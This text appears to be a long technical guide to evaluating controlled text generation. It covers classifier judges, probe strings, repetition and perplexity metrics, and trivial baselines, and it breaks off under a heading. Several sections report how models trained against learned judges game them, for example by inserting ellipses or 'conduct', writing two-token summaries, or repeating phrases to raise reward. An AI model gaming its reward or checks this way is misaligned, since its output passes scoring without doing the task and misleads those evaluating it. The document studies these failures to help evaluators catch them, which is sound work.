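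Pang and colleagues found the same thing in real data from Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked the errors in translations, and a judge learned from these marks to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had left 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("...") unmarked. By the end of reinforcement learning with this judge, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 for the ordinary translation model and never rose above 21.0 for the models trained with the judge.

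In another run the favoured token was "conduct". It made up only 0.01 percent of the tokens in the judge's data, but about 95 percent of its occurrences were labelled error-free. The model began writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. A further run repeatedly produced "in accordance with". These words had the same role as "phone" in the Amazon reviews. Pang and colleagues suspect that if a developer suppressed one such token, the model would switch to others, perhaps harder to recognise.

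### Text unlike the training data

The third judge was trained only on grids ending in 1, so its training did not determine how it would classify other grids. It wrongly passed 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1 and 659 of 1,000 ending in another digit.

The same gap appeared in summarisation. One judge scored whether a summary was faithful to its source articles, but its training data included no summary shorter than seven tokens. After a summariser was trained on the judge's score, over 90 percent of its summaries were at most two tokens long, so they contained almost nothing that could be false.

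BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations, failed in a subtler way. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data had more than 40 percent repeated three-token sequences. Pang and colleagues trained a translation model with BLEURT as the reward and looked at its output for source texts of more than 180 tokens. Translations with over 40 percent repetition scored 42.7 on average, and those with under 20 percent scored 42.3, though a measure of quality should have scored the repetitive ones far lower. Because BLEURT didn't penalize the repetition, the long translations grew more repetitive during training while the reward rose. On the ordinary test set, the average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, which would look like success.

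These experiments used small models, and they show that gaming can happen but not how often. A judge can also fail on text that nobody has optimised against it. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, compared human labels with those of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier built for online comments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.36 when GPT-3 continued sentences taken from the web, and 0.15 when it completed a template in which a person of some profession makes a controversial or hateful remark.

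Zheng and colleagues also built a test with a known shortcut. They used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training set and to the non-toxic ones in the test set. They then flipped a quarter of the training labels to make grammar the more reliable clue. A BERT classifier trained on this data got 6 percent of the test comments right, far worse than guessing. Training methods designed to ignore such shortcuts brought no significant gain on the GPT-3 text unless the researchers could tune them on samples of that text. An evaluator should therefore check the judge on labelled outputs from the systems under comparison, as well as on the dataset that came with it.

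### Accurate values, wrong gradients

Methods that steer by a classifier's gradient face a further problem. Accuracy depends on the probabilities that the classifier outputs, while guidance depends on how those probabilities change when the input moves a little. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) builds an example in which the two come apart. In a simplified form, suppose the true probability of the label is p(x), and the classifier's estimate is

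p̂(x) = p(x) · (1 + δ · sin(nx))

The estimate is never off by more than a fraction δ, but the slope of log p̂(x) differs from the true slope by about δ · n · cos(nx). If δ is 1/n and n is 1,000, the probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percent, but the slope is wrong by as much as 1. Raising n while keeping δ at 1/n makes the classifier more accurate but does not reduce the error in the slope.

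The example uses numerical data, but it also applies to language models because guidance acts on their internal activations, which are numbers. A guiding classifier with excellent test accuracy can therefore push the generator in a direction that has little to do with the attribute.

### The probe-string test

A useful test before any evaluation is to give the judge texts that no reader would accept and record how many pass. Most of these probes need no new labels. The table gives an example of each kind of probe, with its score from the toy classifier, which passes any text scoring above 0.5.

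| Probe | Example | Toy score | What a pass reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | great delicious | 0.94 | Attribute words are enough without a sentence |
| Repeated word | great great great great | 0.998 | Repetition carries no penalty |
| Shuffled sentence | soup great was the | 0.82 | Word order hardly matters |
| Negated sentence | The soup was not great | 0.82 | The judge misses negation |
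| Empty text | | 0.50 | The judge has a default label |
| Broken text without the attribute | athe athe athe | 0.50 | Broken text gets a default label |

The toy classifier passes the first four probes. It narrowly fails the last two because it has no bias term. Adding 0.1 to every sum would raise both scores to 0.52, and every empty output would then count as positive.

Testing a real judge takes at least a hundred strings of each kind. The judge's test set can supply the sentences to shuffle and negate. An evaluator can get broken text by turning up the control strength on the generator under test until its output becomes incoherent, then discarding any string that contains attribute words. Each probe should run for every label the evaluation will request, because a judge may pass all broken text as negative and none as positive. A language-model judge should get the same strings inside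 the exact rubric prompt used in the evaluation. If the rubric includes an instruction to ignore fluency, the judge is right to pass a word list, and the pass rate then shows how many such strings the other measures must catch.

A low pass rate also needs careful interpretation. If the true rate is 3 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance that none of 100 probes will pass (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). An optimiser that tries millions of texts will find the exceptions. The test also can't find a weakness that the evaluator didn't think of, and few people would have thought to include "conduct".

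Published results suggest that many sentiment classifiers would do badly. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on film-review sentences and reached 94 percent accuracy. They then damaged the test sentences and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. A judge that chose between the two labels at random would give the same label half the time.

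| Damage to the sentence | Label unchanged |
|---|---|
| Words sorted alphabetically | 83.3% |
| Words in reverse order | 82.5% |
| Words shuffled | 84.8% |
| Least important half of the words replaced by an important one | 81.3% |
| Least important half deleted | 82.5% |

The classifier's average confidence was 99.1 percent across all the kinds of damage Gupta and colleagues tried, hardly lower than the 99.8 percent for intact sentences. But when they showed crowd workers a sample of the damaged texts from several language tasks, the workers called about 95 percent of the reordered texts and all of the texts with repeated words meaningless.

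In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with three types of network. 84 percent of the correct sentiment predictions stayed the same after shuffling. The sentiment of a single prominent word predicted the label of the whole sentence at least 60 percent of the time.

A judge can reasonably label a shuffled rave review positive, since a reader could also guess the reviewer's mood from the words. The label becomes misleading when an evaluator takes it as evidence that the text is a positive review. One remedy is to let the judge label text as invalid. Gupta and colleagues added "invalid" as a third label and trained the classifier on both damaged and intact sentences. It then recognised 96.4 percent of the damaged sentences, and its accuracy on intact ones fell only to 92.8 percent. Rejecting texts on which the original classifier had low confidence caught only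 36 percent of the damaged sentences. Training on one kind of damage could also help the classifier detect other kinds, which matters because a generator may break text in unanticipated ways.

### Separating guiding and evaluation classifiers

The classifier used to guide generation should not also give the final score. A method that optimises against a classifier will produce some texts that the classifier mislabels, and the same classifier will then count those texts as successes.

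*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports results for four systems that revise their text using a classifier's gradient. For each system, it gives the average probability of positive sentiment according to the guiding classifier and two external judges, one trained on Yelp reviews and the other on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| System | Guiding classifier | Yelp judge | SST-2 judge |
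|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 |
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 |
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 |

BOLT scores 6 points higher than MuCoLa on the guiding classifier, but 10 and 2 points lower on the two external judges. The guiding classifier therefore ranked the two systems in the wrong order for sentiment, though this doesn't settle which is better overall, because BOLT's text was more fluent. DAB, the system the paper proposes, scores higher than the other three on every judge, so its lead doesn't depend on the guiding classifier.

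Part of the inflation comes from selection. DAB generates a series of candidates and returns the one that scores best on the guiding classifier, a practice the paper describes as common. Any classifier used to choose among outputs this way becomes a guiding classifier, even if it wasn't used to generate them. So does a classifier that a developer used to pick the control strength or decide when to stop training.

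The evaluation classifier should also have different training data from the guiding classifier. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) tested MuCoLa and other methods with guiding classifiers trained on either SST-2 or Yelp, and scored the outputs with three external judges, including one trained on each of those datasets. For every method, guidance trained on one of the two datasets did worse on the judge trained on the other. Using a separate model is therefore not enough to make a judge neutral, because a model trained on the same reviews may have learned the same spurious patterns. The paper treats the third judge, trained on 15 datasets, as the most reliable.

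Using a judge with a different architecture is a further precaution, because networks with the same design and pretraining may make similar mistakes. Evaluators should use at least two external judges that differ in training data and design, and report all their scores. If the ranking of the generators changes with the judge, the scores don't establish which generator is better.

### What a second classifier does not fix

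Suppose two judges each pass 5 percent of bad texts. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.25 percent of bad texts will pass both. If they share a weakness and pass the same bad texts, the figure is still 5 percent, and the second judge makes evaluators more confident without catching any more bad texts.

Reliance on single words is a weakness of this kind. Gupta and colleagues compared eleven models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed in size, pretraining and design, and two were older recurrent networks that read words in sequence. On damaged inputs, the models kept their original answer 67 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three possible answers. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

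The training data explain much of this. When Gupta and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier only on shuffled sentences, it still labelled 92 percent of ordinary sentences correctly, 2 points below the version trained on unshuffled text. If word order adds so little to accuracy, training does little to make a network of any design use it. The same types of model can use word order when the task requires it. After Pham and colleagues trained them to recognise ungrammatical sentences, the models rejected nearly all shuffled sentences.

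A second sentiment classifier is therefore good at detecting text that exploits shortcuts specific to one dataset, such as the word "phone", but poor at detecting text that just repeats "great". To catch such repetition, the evaluator needs a judge trained to reject broken text, or separate measures of repetition and fluency.

### A classifier satisfied by a code

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, August 2026) describes a case in which the guiding classifier reported success but an external judge found almost none.

 

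Their systems write restaurant reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, the writer's labelled gender, type of cuisine, and tense. An encoder turns each training review into a code of 32 numbers per attribute, and the generator learns to write reviews from that code. Small classifiers, called heads, learn to predict each attribute from the code.

A user who wants a negative review of a bar in the past tense has no review to encode, so the system has to make up a code. The obvious way is to search for a code that the heads classify as requested. For each attribute a, the search minimises

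CE(W_a · z_a, c_a)

where z_a is the part of the code for that attribute, W_a holds the weights of its head, c_a is the requested value, and CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as the head gives the requested value a higher probability. The search takes 50 steps and does what it should, since the heads end up classifying the code as requested.

Bing and Shao then scored the finished text with the benchmark's official classifiers, which the search had not used. Three attributes have two values and cuisine has five, so random guessing would average (50 + 50 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 42.5 percent. The four systems scored 41.5, 43.0, 45.3 and 46.9 percent. One output began "class class class Class Class Class Kids". A language-model judge read 20 samples from one system and found no fluent reviews. Nine were jumbled words, and eleven were off the subject or incoherent.

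This happens because nothing in the search formula keeps the code close to those the generator learned from. A head multiplies the code by its weights, so a larger code in the right direction keeps raising the probability of the requested value, much as each extra "great" raises the toy's score. To measure the drift, Bing and Shao encoded 4,000 training reviews and calculated how far other codes lay from the average, in units of the normal spread. The code of a real review lay at about 1.0, while the codes found by the search lay at 3.3 and 3.7 on the two systems they measured. In the larger system, these codes changed the generator's activations by 3.3 times their own size at the first layer and 85 times at the last.

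Two further experiments support this explanation. Searching longer or in bigger steps left the score within 5 points of chance, so the search had not stopped too early. Adding a penalty for distance from the training codes raised accuracy from 43.0 to 57.5 percent on the smaller system and from 41.5 to 52.9 percent on the larger one. A small network that predicts the average code for the requested attributes did better still without any search, reaching 67.7 and 81.7 percent.

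The guiding classifier's heads scored only the code, never the text itself, so this text didn't fool them as a fluent review with "great" pushed to the front would. Developers who watched the training metrics and the heads would have seen nothing wrong, and only a judge of the finished text could expose the failure.

### Default labels on broken text

External judges can also credit broken text by accident. In the benchmark's main test of unseen combinations, every request was for the same one: a negative review, labelled male, of an American restaurant, in the present tense. The larger system's broken text scored 64.2 percent on this test, averaged over five training runs, against 41.3 percent on the other 39 combinations. Its accuracy on each attribute shows what happened:

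| Attribute | Requested value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | negative | 83.8% |
| Gender | male | 100% |
| Cuisine | American | 5.2% |
| Tense | present | 67.7% |

The classifiers tended to label incoherent strings of words as "negative", "male", "present", and some cuisine other than American. Three of these four defaults happened to match the requested labels.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a general reason for such defaults. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the mix of labels in the training data. In the image classifiers that Kang and colleagues examined internally, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' fixed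 bias terms determined the output. This tendency towards a constant prediction held across several image datasets and one dataset of product reviews, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network.

With two equally common labels, the constant is near 0.5, and a slight bias toward one label is enough to give every broken text that label. This is compatible with the 99 percent confidence that Gupta and colleagues measured on damaged sentences, because a shuffled review still contains attribute words familiar from training, while word soup may contain none. A confidence threshold might therefore catch some word soup but still miss a text that just repeats "great".

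The size of the effect depends on the judge. In a simpler test with only positive and negative reviews, Bing and Shao had two classifiers score the same broken text. One gave it 50.0 percent, which is what a judge would give if it put the same label on everything and half the requests were positive. The other gave it 91.6 percent, with 100 percent on positive requests and 83 percent on negative ones. Bing and Shao attribute this high score to a default of "positive", but that explanation fits the breakdown poorly, because a judge that always answered "positive" would have scored zero on the negative requests. More likely, some sentiment words survived in the broken text, and only the second judge responded to them.

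Evaluators can guard against default labels by requesting every value of an attribute equally often and reporting accuracy for each value separately. A judge with a fixed default will then show accuracy near 100 percent for one value and near zero for the others. Splitting the combinations into two large groups does not fully remove the problem. Bing and Shao also report a test that holds out half of the 40 combinations, and they consider this test free of the artefact. But on three systems, the broken text scored 48.5 to 52.8 percent on the unseen half and 34.5 to 40.1 percent on the seen half. For each system, the two halves average between 42 and 45 percent, which is about chance, so the defaults probably matched the unseen half more often.

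### Knowing which judge produced the score

All of these checks assume that the evaluator knows which classifier produced a published score. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran systems from 2022 and 2023 that control sentiment, topic and toxicity, and found a case where the original paper didn't match the code. According to the paper, Perspective API had measured toxicity, but the evaluation script that its authors shared used a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on a public dataset of toxic comments.

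Lorandi and Belz tried both DeBERTa and Perspective, and reported only the DeBERTa scores because they were closer to the published ones. Even so, the share of non-toxic outputs was 96.9 percent for one system, against a published 90.7 percent, and 99.9 percent for another, against 95.7 percent. Toxicity was the least reproducible of the measures they compared. The ranking of the systems did not change on any measure, so the discrepancy affected the size of the scores but not, as far as the published figures show, the conclusions.

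It did hide that the judge was not fully independent of the systems it scored. The systems had learned to avoid toxicity from the same dataset of comments used to train DeBERTa, but a reader of the paper would have thought the scores came from an outside service.

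## Measuring repetition and fluency

A judge that looks only for the attribute can pass a list of attribute words, a loop, or one stock sentence returned for every prompt. Evaluators therefore measure repetition and fluency separately. Each of the usual measures detects some failures and misses others:

| Measure | Loops within a text | Same text in every sample | Ungrammatical text |
|---|---|---|---|
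| Distinct-n, text by text | Yes | No | No |
| Distinct-n, all samples pooled | Partly | Yes | No |
| Self-BLEU | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity | No, loops lower it | No | Often |
| Acceptability classifier | Within a sentence | No | Usually |
| Judge with a label for broken text | Usually | No | Usually |

### Repetition within one text

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and a text of m words contains m − n + 1 of them. Distinct-n is

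distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The share of repeated n-grams is 1 − distinct-n. The table shows the results of both formulas for three samples that Khalifa and colleagues obtained for the label "very positive". The first two come from REINFORCE, which trained the model only to satisfy the classifier, and the third from their own method, GDC.

| Sample | Distinct-1 | Repeated words | Distinct-2 | Repeated pairs | Attribute words |
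|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality | 5/8 | 3/8 | 7/7 | 0 | 6/8 |
| High quality performance high quality performance product | 4/7 | 3/7 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 4/7 |
| This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable | 9/9 | 0 | 8/8 | 0 | 3/9 |

The first sample uses "quality" three times and "beautiful" twice, but no pair of words occurs more than once. Even "beautiful beautiful" counts as a new pair. An evaluator who reported only distinct-2 would give this sample a perfect score.

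Distinct-n falls only when a sequence of at least n words repeats. The second sample repeats a three-word phrase, so its distinct-3 is 4/5, but its distinct-4 is 4/4. Distinct-1 is therefore most useful for catching repeated attribute words, while larger values of n catch repeated phrases. Small choices in text preparation also affect the scores. These figures treat "High" and "high" as the same word. If they counted separately, the second sample would score 5/7 on distinct-1 and 5/6 on distinct-2.

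The last column assumes that "beautiful", "high", "quality", "rich", "entertaining" and "enjoyable" are the attribute words. They make up 75 percent of the first sample, 57 percent of the second and 33 percent of the third. But if "incredibly" and "extremely" also count, the third sample rises to 56 percent, almost the same as the second. A high share is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more informative alongside distinct-1, because the third sample uses each attribute word only once. Broken text like "athe athe athe" has a low distinct-1 and no attribute words.

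### Sameness across samples

The stock sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" has ten different words out of ten, so its distinct-1 is 1, the maximum. If an evaluator pools 10,000 copies of it, distinct-1 falls to 10/100,000, or 0.0001. The evaluator needs to compare the pooled score with that of another set of the same size, because 10,000 varied sentences would also reuse many words.

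Self-BLEU measures sameness more directly. It applies BLEU, the overlap measure from translation, to each sample, with all the other samples taking the place of the human translation:

BLEU-N(i) = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

Self-BLEU-N = average of BLEU-N(i) over all samples i

Here p_n is the share of the n-grams in sample i that also occur in another sample. If an n-gram occurs several times in sample i, it counts at most as many times as its highest count in any single other sample. BP lowers the score of samples shorter than the text they are compared with, and it equals 1 when the lengths match. A high Self-BLEU means the samples resemble each other.

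Self-BLEU-2 measures repetition across a set of samples by scoring each one against the others and averaging the scores. For example, a set might contain "the soup was great", "the soup was cold" and "the staff were kind". In the first, three of the four words and two of the three pairs of adjacent words also occur in the other two, so its BLEU-2 is √(3/4 · 2/3), or 0.71. The second gets the same score. The third shares only "the" and no pairs, so it scores 0. The average is 0.47. Three identical sentences would score 1.

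An output that exactly copies another scores 1, so the model that produced one of two stock sentences about 80 percent of the time must have had a Self-BLEU of about 0.80 or more, however varied the rest of its output was. But Self-BLEU does not detect loops within a single text. The texts "great great great" and "lovely lovely lovely" share no words, so their Self-BLEU is 0.

Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of samples because each additional sample is another chance to find a match, so evaluators should use the same number for every system. It is also slow to compute because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, and 10,000 samples require about 100 million comparisons. Scoring a random 1,000 from each system cuts that to about a million.

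Counting exact duplicates takes much less computation and should come first. Khalifa and colleagues print the number of copies beside each sample, which makes the collapse obvious. They also rank the tokens in 68,000 samples from each method by frequency, using only samples that met the requirement. This check shows whether a method relies on a small vocabulary even when it never repeats a sentence.

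### Perplexity and loops

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of m tokens, where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Scrambled or ungrammatical text usually has high perplexity, so evaluators often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency.

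This reading fails for loops because a language model soon assigns a high probability to the next repeat. Suppose a model gives the first "great" a probability of 0.001 and every later one 0.3. A run of four then has a perplexity of 13.9, and a run of twenty has a perplexity of 4.4. As the loop grows, perplexity approaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In practice it can fall further, since the probability of a repeated phrase usually keeps rising.

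Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how repetition affects perplexity. They took 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles, repeated the end of each one, and calculated the perplexity with GPT-2 Large.

| Repeated ending | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
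| Last token, 12 times | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating the last ten tokens of each text twelve times made every text worse but cut mean perplexity by a factor of 85. Part of the drop comes from the added length, since longer texts tend to have lower perplexity.

The mean in the second row is also misleading. One extra token raised the perplexity of 70 percent of the texts, as it should, but the mean fell by almost half because a few very short or odd texts with enormous perplexities dominated it. An evaluator who also reports the median would notice this.

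The same thing happens in steered models. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models towards emotions such as calm and happiness, and compared the perplexity of their output at a weak setting and at one ten times as strong. Three of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Weak steering | Strong steering | Jeong's description |
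|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | incoherent |

The repetitive output included phrases like "contentment contentment". Jeong uses the ratio between the two perplexities to sort models into these groups, and the ratio identifies the incoherent ones. It doesn't separate the other two groups, because perplexity fell by a larger factor in the Gemma-2 model than in the Gemma-3 model. Either the Gemma-2 output is also repetitive, or perplexity can fall this far without repetition, and evaluators can only tell which by reading the text.

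*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used a stronger evaluator, Llama 3.1 8B, to measure the perplexity of altered models' output, but the results still did not match the coherence ratings. The paper suggests that highly repetitive output may be the reason. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025), looping passages had such low perplexity that the paper warns against using perplexity alone to detect them.

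*Angular Steering* (2025) still takes low, stable perplexity across its steering settings as evidence of coherence. High perplexity did coincide with gibberish in that paper, so it was useful for detecting incoherent text. But low perplexity should count as evidence of fluency only alongside a repetition measure.

### Good text with high perplexity

Short text can also have high perplexity even when nothing is wrong with it. In the Wikipedia sample, many sentences shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. One sentence about Nero's popular rulings scored 77.3, and another about his obsession with popularity scored 187.9. Together they scored only 60.6, because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict. A system that writes short replies will therefore look less fluent than one that writes long replies of the same quality.

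Perplexity is also more sensitive to punctuation than it should be. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from each text, and the mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280, though few readers would consider the missing mark a serious loss of quality.

Choosing less predictable words has a similar effect. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text. The watermark pushes Llama 2 7B away from its most probable tokens, which raised the median perplexity of 200-token texts from 4.22 to 9.58. This increase was expected, and the paper reports perplexity only because papers on watermarking customarily do. Higher perplexity means that the text is less predictable, but it doesn't measure how much worse the text reads.

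Holtzman and colleagues recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest possible value. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages, for up to 200 tokens each. Searching for highly probable continuations gave text that was more predictable than the human originals and tended to loop. Sampling from the model's full distribution gave text that was less predictable than the originals and often incoherent. Evaluators who use perplexity therefore need both an upper and a lower limit. Probability also varied much more from word to word in human writing than in the loops.

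### Acceptability classifiers

Another way to measure fluency is to train a classifier on sentences that people have labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 papers on style transfer and found that only ten measured fluency automatically, nine of them using perplexity. Krishna and colleagues objected that perplexity has no upper bound and that unnatural sentences made of common words can score well on it. They instead used a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for acceptability, and reported the share of outputs the classifier accepted.

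| Text | Formality data | Shakespeare data |
|---|---|---|
| References written by people | 89.7% | 79.1% |
| UNMT, a system from 2019 | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| DLSM, a system from 2020 | 53.7% | 49.4% |

The gap between people and the two systems is large enough to be useful, and a percentage is easier to interpret than a perplexity. But the classifier rejected about a tenth of the human references for formality and a fifth of those for Shakespeare. Some of the Shakespeare references are lines from the plays, and a classifier trained on other kinds of sentences probably marks some of their older grammar as errors, so a system that imitated Shakespeare perfectly could score lower as a result. Evaluators should compare a system's acceptance rate with that of human text in the same style, not with 100 percent.

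A classifier that scores one sentence at a time also misses problems that only appear in a longer text. A paragraph that repeats one correct sentence ten times would pass, and so would the stock sentence about journalism. Acceptability also doesn't show whether a system has done its task. When a system copied its input, the acceptance rates were 88.4 and 79.1 percent, about the same as for the references, because people had written the input.

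Like any other judge, an acceptability classifier needs the probe-string test before use. The repeated-word and shuffled probes matter most because evaluators add the classifier to catch such text.

### Judges that flag broken text

A language-model judge can check for several kinds of damage at once if instructed to. *SAEScientist-Bench*, published in September 2026, tests how well AI agents find the internal feature of a model that stands for a concept, such as Portuguese or real-estate listings. It then steers the model with the chosen feature. The judge, GPT-4o, sees three unlabeled answers to each instruction in random order: one from the unsteered model, one steered with the feature, and one steered in a random direction. It rates each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept and from 0 to 4 for how well it follows the instruction, then marks yes or no for whether the text has collapsed into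 loops or incoherence.

The steering score measures how far the concept rating of the steered answers exceeds that of the better of the two comparison answers. It uses no other rating, so broken text can still score well. For real-estate listings, one agent chose a broader feature than two of its rivals. That feature steered more strongly, but the share of broken outputs rose from 32.5 to 52.5 percent. The benchmark records the flag for broken text separately, so a reader can see both changes.

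The benchmark's method for setting the steering strength of a feature that an agent has picked is also meant to prevent such damage. It searches for a strength that leaves at least 90 percent of test outputs intact. But it tests only five prompts, so all five have to pass. A feature that breaks a fifth of its outputs would still pass about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An evaluator needs a hundred prompts or more to enforce a 10 percent limit on broken outputs.

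Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, used a single label instead. Their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, classified each output as a normal answer without the concept, an answer related to the concept, or corrupted text, which the instructions describe as "nonsense, heavy repetition, broken symbols".

To check the judge, one person labelled 102 outputs under the same rules and agreed with the judge on 94 percent of them. The person also labelled as corrupted 98 percent of the texts the judge marked that way (precision), and the judge found 96 percent of the texts the person considered corrupted (recall). The judge was less reliable on normal answers, with a precision of 84 percent.

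About half of the texts in this check were corrupted, far more than in most evaluations. The judge wrongly flagged about one in 50 intact texts. If only 50 of 1,000 outputs were corrupted, it would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 19 of the other 950, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single wrongly flagged text. The outputs in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for a loop to develop. Evaluators with longer texts should repeat the check on those.

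A three-way label is also ambiguous when text that games the judge fits two of the categories. "Contentment contentment contentment" is both related to contentment and heavily repetitive, and the instructions don't specify which label takes priority. The judge may count such an output as a success in one run and a failure in another. A separate yes-or-no flag for repetition lets the judge record both facts.

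It also helps to count each kind of damage separately, because a single rate for all broken passages can hide differences between methods. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, plots drifted under every method, including no steering. Incoherence rose most under constant steering, and the voice of a chat assistant appeared almost only in steered text.

### Thresholds from human text

A cut-off for distinct-n has to depend on text length, because common words recur in any long text. The first sentence of the Gettysburg Address has 29 different words out of 30, so its distinct-1 is 0.97. Over the first two paragraphs, distinct-1 falls to 71/102, or 0.70, even though the text is not degenerate. Distinct-2 is less sensitive to length, and is still 97/101, or 0.96, for the same two paragraphs.

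*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* lists limits for steered text of under 25 percent for repeated single words, 30 percent for repeated word pairs and 20 percent for repeated four-word sequences. If these rates mean 1 − distinct-n, the first REINFORCE sample exceeds the limit for single words, and the second exceeds the limits for both single words and pairs. But the two paragraphs by Lincoln also exceed the single-word limit, with 30 percent repeated words, so a limit that works for one-sentence outputs can reject good longer ones.

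One remedy is to correct the formula. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect if all words were equally likely. With C words in total and a vocabulary of V words,

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. A program that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 will produce about 19.8 different words in 20 picks, about 181 in 200, and about 865 in 2,000. Distinct-1 falls from 0.99 to 0.43 although the program hasn't changed, while EAD stays close to 1.

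The correction brought the scores closer to human ratings of variety. Across ten dialogue systems, the rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. The correction doesn't always remove the effect of length, because some words are more common than others. On Twitter data, Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that EAD still fell for longer texts. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff with BREAD* (2023), which measures redundancy in web documents, divides its scores by the lowest value possible at each length. It also caps the length used in this correction, because the results for long documents were otherwise unstable.

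A simpler and safer method is to take the limits from human text of the same genre. An evaluator could collect 500 human reviews, cut them to the length of the generated ones, and calculate distinct-1, distinct-2 and perplexity with the same software settings. The limit for distinct-n can then be the value that 95 percent of the human reviews exceed. If 30 percent of a system's outputs fall below that limit, the system repeats itself more than people do. Perplexity needs both a lower and an upper limit, and Self-BLEU needs equal numbers of human and generated texts.

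Cutting texts to a fixed length can hide a loop that starts late. For long outputs, evaluators do better to calculate the measures on successive stretches of, say, 100 words and keep the worst result. The unmodified model should go through the same tests.

A limit on measured repetition also transfers to new models better than a limit on control strength. *Steering the Language Axis* steered four models from English to Chinese, and the layers where strong steering caused repetition varied between models, so a setting that was safe for one model could cause repetition in another.

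## Running trivial baselines and combining the scores

By this stage an evaluator has scored each system on the target attribute, repetition, fluency and, in style transfer, similarity to the source text. An accuracy of 59 percent or a similarity of 39 is hard to interpret without a comparison. A trivial baseline, a system that plainly does not do the task, provides one. The evaluator runs it on the same inputs as the real systems and reports its scores in the same table. If a program that returns its input unchanged scores as well as a published system, the published system may still be good, but its score is not evidence of that.

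Five baselines cover most of the known shortcuts. The table shows what each might output for the task of making "the service was slow" positive, along with the output's score from the toy classifier. The classifier passes any text that scores above 0.5.

| Baseline | Output | Toy score | Measure that should expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | the service was slow | 0.31 | Attribute score |
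| Return a random positive sentence | The noodles were delicious | 0.77 | Similarity to the input |
| Return one stock sentence | The soup was great | 0.82 | Similarity to the input, count of duplicates |
| Append an attribute word | the service was slow great | 0.67 | Fluency, sometimes |
| Repeat attribute words | great great great great | 0.998 | Fluency, distinct-1 |

Open-ended generation has no source text, so the evaluator uses the uncontrolled model's output instead, both as a baseline and as the text to append a word to. Random sentences of the target style are an especially informative baseline here, because a real positive review passes any reasonable test of sentiment, fluency and repetition, and fails only when the evaluator checks its relevance to the prompt.

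### What copying scores

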